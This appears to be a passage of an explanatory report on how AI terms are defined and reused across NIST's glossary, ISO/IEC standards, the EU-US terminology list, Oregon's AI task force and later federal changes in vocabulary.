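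NIST's glossary collects definitions, while ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC TS 5723 each contain definitions agreed through a formal procedure. The EU and the US began a joint list of AI terms by comparing their definitions, then agreed on one wording for each term.

### Standards inside the glossary: "transparency"

ISO/IEC 22989 covers general AI concepts and terminology, while TS 5723 covers trustworthiness in AI and other fields. TS 5723 is a technical specification, a type of document that ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing or lacks enough agreement for a full standard.

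Each document gives experts an agreed vocabulary, but the two do not always agree with each other. The glossary's entry for "transparency" includes definitions from both. In the Oregon copy it fills four columns:

1. **ISO/IEC TS 5723:** a clear and understandable presentation of information or, for systems, a property that implies openness and accountability.
2. **A 2019 draft NIST report on attacks against machine learning:** "Understanding the working logic of the model."
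3. **ISO/IEC 22989, for organizations:** communicating appropriate activities and decisions to relevant stakeholders in a way they can understand.
4. **ISO/IEC 22989, for systems:** making appropriate information about the system available to relevant stakeholders.

In the glossary, a line from a draft report appears between definitions that went through an international procedure. Readers can tell them apart only by the citation tags, and only if they know what the tags mean.

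Whether a model counts as transparent can depend on the definition used. Suppose a lender publishes its model's data sources, performance and limitations, but the model is so complex that even its engineers cannot follow how it works. The model is transparent under the ISO/IEC 22989 definition for systems but not under the draft report's. If the lender instead uses a simple scoring formula and keeps it secret, the results are reversed, because the engineers understand the formula but applicants know nothing about it.

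Copying a definition out of a standard also separates it from the definitions around it. The ISO/IEC 22989 text in the glossary still has the number "3.5.13" after "stakeholders", which refers to the standard's own definition of that word. In the Oregon copy, the entry for "stakeholder" instead has two definitions from other documents. One of them, from TS 5723, includes anyone who perceives themselves to be affected. A company that wants to promise transparency in the ISO/IEC 22989 sense should therefore cite the standard itself.

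### The EU-US list

In December 2022 the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (2022), a forum for officials from both sides, planned a shared set of AI terms that would build on work by ISO, the OECD and IEEE. The first edition of the Council's resulting *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* had 65 terms. It came out on 31 May 2023, two months after NIST's guide, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement*.

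The experts who wrote it chose terms they considered essential to a risk-based approach to AI and useful for cooperation. For most terms, a table lists an EU definition, a US definition or both, along with the final one. Sometimes the experts adopted one side's definition. For "reliability" they chose the EU's, that a system behaves as expected even with new inputs, over an OECD definition about how close initial estimates are to later ones. For "safety" they used the US side's choice, which came from TS 5723.

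They often combined EU and NIST definitions. For example, their definition of "trustworthy AI" includes the EU expert group's three components and NIST's seven characteristics, so a product has to satisfy both lists to meet it.

Many of the US definitions evidently came from NIST's glossary. They have the same citation tags, and the definition of "traceability" includes an editor's note from the glossary that "chain of custody" is a related term. At least one person, Reva Schwartz, worked on both projects. She co-wrote the guide and is among the six experts named in the second edition, three of whom worked at NIST. The list does not show who wrote which definition.

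Reuse introduced some sourcing errors. The EU-US list credits its definition of "test" to the National Security Commission on AI, but the Oregon copy credits the same sentence to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime.

The Council did not aim for complete harmonization and left out 41 terms that were then under discussion in legislative or other official processes, including "artificial intelligence". In the autumn of 2023, the European Commission and NIST invited comments on the first edition and received 34 contributions. The second edition of the Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, released on 5 April 2024, added 13 terms and amended 24. Four of the new terms, including "AI system" and "deep fake", were among the 41 left out earlier.

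The two editions together cover 78 terms. Readers need both because the second contains only new and amended entries. It lists "deep learning" as amended but gives no new definition of it.

Of the original 65 terms, 24 received no comments, which the experts call "evidence of an emerging consensus". This is weak evidence. There were only 34 contributions, so many entries may have received no comments because few people looked at them closely.

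The list has no entry for "transparency", and the term is not among the 41 the experts set aside. The closest entry is "opacity", which applies when a system's workings or output are "unavailable or incomprehensible to all stakeholders". Taken literally, this means a lending model is not opaque as long as its developer understands it, even if applicants can learn nothing about it.

NTIA later cited the EU-US list for the meaning of "accountability". The wording came from TS 5723, and NIST's compilers had also copied it into the glossary. Such repetition can make a definition seem to have several independent sources when it has only one.

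### Oregon's search for legal definitions

Oregon's *HB 4153* (2024) created a 14-member task force to identify which AI definitions legislators should use in future laws. The law required members to start with federal terms and to align their choices "as closely as possible" with the terms in federal rules.

Franco (2024), in *Foundational Documents for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Definitions*, presented NIST's glossary to Oregon's Joint Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in July 2024 and explained that each term could have up to five definitions. According to the task force's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2024), members did not want to "reinvent the wheel" but found the list very long. They split into three workgroups, on applications, ethics and technology, to find the most important terms. The applications group used ChatGPT to speed up its search.

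The task force then put 30 definitions into a questionnaire. The handout from Oregon's Legislative Policy and Research Office's *AI Definitions Questionnaire for the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has only 29, because it lacks "systemic risk". Each term had a single definition, except that "distributor" appeared twice in slightly different forms. The definitions came from these sources:

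| Source | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) | 9 | Bias, fairness, transparency, trustworthy AI |
| NIST's glossary | 8 | Algorithm, autonomy, large language model |
| President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | 5 | Artificial intelligence, machine learning |
| EU AI Act | 4 | Distributor, risk |
| Task force members | 3 | Algorithmic discrimination, deployer |
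| National Security Agency | 1 | Deepfake |

The task force used another source for several of the words that have the most definitions in the glossary. The Oregon copy has five definitions each of "accuracy" and "bias" and four of "transparency", but for all three the task force used the IAPP, a professional body that gives one definition of each.

When the task force used the glossary, it usually did not record which definition it had picked. The exception is "impact assessment", which it labeled "NIST Glossary - definition 1". It credited NIST for "algorithm", although it had chosen the second of five definitions, which the glossary attributes to a comptroller's office. It cited NIST's glossary "with some modifications" for "autonomy", but apart from American spelling, the text is identical to that in the second edition of the EU-US list.

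The definition of "large language model" shows why the original source matters. It comes from a book chapter on AI in economic policymaking and divides these models into "generative or discriminatory". The usual technical term is "discriminative", which describes a model that sorts things into categories and has nothing to do with unfair treatment. The EU-US experts repeated the mistake in their first edition but removed it in April 2024. Oregon's questionnaire still used the old wording that October, in the same list as a definition of "algorithmic discrimination".

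Of the 450 people who opened the questionnaire, 187 completed it. Eight definitions drew unusually strong disagreement, including those of "artificial intelligence", "bias", "fairness" and "trustworthy AI". None of the eight came from NIST's glossary. This doesn't show that the glossary's definitions were better, because people argue less about "dependability" than about "fairness". One person commented that "bias" already had a "non-sociological meaning" in the information industry, which is the kind of difference the glossary was meant to reveal.

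When asked about their sources of definitions, seven respondents named the glossary, more than named any other source but under 4% of those who completed the questionnaire. The respondents were not a representative sample, since the task force chose the initial recipients and encouraged them to share the link.

On 3 December 2024 all ten voting members present approved the task force's recommendations, which made the glossary the "primary federal resource for drafting legislation in Oregon". The secondary sources were the IAPP's list of terms, ISO/IEC 22989, the OECD's AI principles and the EU AI Act. For particular industries, the task force mentioned a glossary from the Food and Drug Administration and a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI.

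The glossary is a federal resource, but most of its definitions come from non-federal sources. A drafter who copies one may be using the words of a textbook or an international standard. Copying a definition therefore fits poorly with a law that asked for alignment with federal rules, unless a federal agency wrote that definition.

The task force gave no rule for choosing among the glossary's definitions. Members preferred to let legislators decide which one suited a particular policy, and the task force's guidelines help only a little with that. In them, members advise drafters to check whether existing law already covers the problem, to define uses of AI instead of particular technologies, to remember that technical definitions tend to last longer, and to be cautious about definitions from other jurisdictions. When members pointed out that this last point was hard to reconcile with recommending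 the EU AI Act, the chair, Skip Newberry, replied that advising caution did not rule out using such definitions and that the Act was only a secondary source.

Newberry had also argued for the glossary because NIST updates it regularly, but the legislature's lawyers had told the task force that when an Oregon law refers to an outside definition, the definition stays as it was when the law took effect. A bill that simply said "as defined in NIST's glossary" would therefore refer to the glossary as it stood on that day, and the glossary is a spreadsheet with no version numbers. The bill would also often refer to several definitions at once. Drafters would do better to copy the chosen definition into the bill.

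The task force's recommendations were advisory. HB 4153 ended the task force on 1 January 2025 and did not assign anyone to check whether later bills followed the recommendations. Counting the bills that cite the glossary would not show this, because a bill that doesn't define AI may be following the advice to rely on existing law.

### North Carolina and HITRUST

North Carolina uses the glossary more directly, as the default source of definitions for the state's AI glossary. This suits a reference meant to help state agency staff understand AI terms, because an imperfect definition does less harm there than in a statute.

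HITRUST, a US organization that certifies companies' information security, has a glossary for its AI security certification. It edits some of the definitions it takes from NIST's glossary, and takes others directly from sources such as ISO/IEC 22989, which it uses for "AI agent". Editing makes sense because assessors need wording that fits the certification's requirements, but anyone who quotes an edited definition should credit both HITRUST and the original source.

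Both organizations chose among the definitions of a term, whereas NIST had left that choice to readers. This makes their glossaries easier to use, but readers may not realize that a term had other definitions.

### Changes in federal vocabulary since 2025

On 20 January 2025, seven weeks after Oregon's vote, President Trump revoked the executive order that had supplied five of the questionnaire's definitions. The task force had not recommended the order as a source, so its advice did not become outdated. The order's definition of "artificial intelligence" also remained in US law, because Biden had taken it from a statute.

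The same day, Trump revoked a 2021 order on diversity that NIST's glossary cites. The citation is still a correct record of what the order said, but a reader could mistake the order for current policy because the glossary does not mark sources that are no longer in force.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to revise the AI RMF. One of the glossary's definitions of "trustworthy AI" is the framework's list of seven characteristics, so if NIST changes the list, that definition will describe only the old version. The definition's tag, "NIST_AI_RMF_1.0", identifies that version.

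The September 2026 order on "super intelligence" changed only the name for AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that is far more capable than people, but in federal usage the term can now include a spam filter. An agency that announces a "super intelligence" purchase could easily alarm readers who know only the older meaning.

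NIST has not linked any change in the glossary to these measures, and outsiders could detect an unannounced edit only by comparing saved copies.
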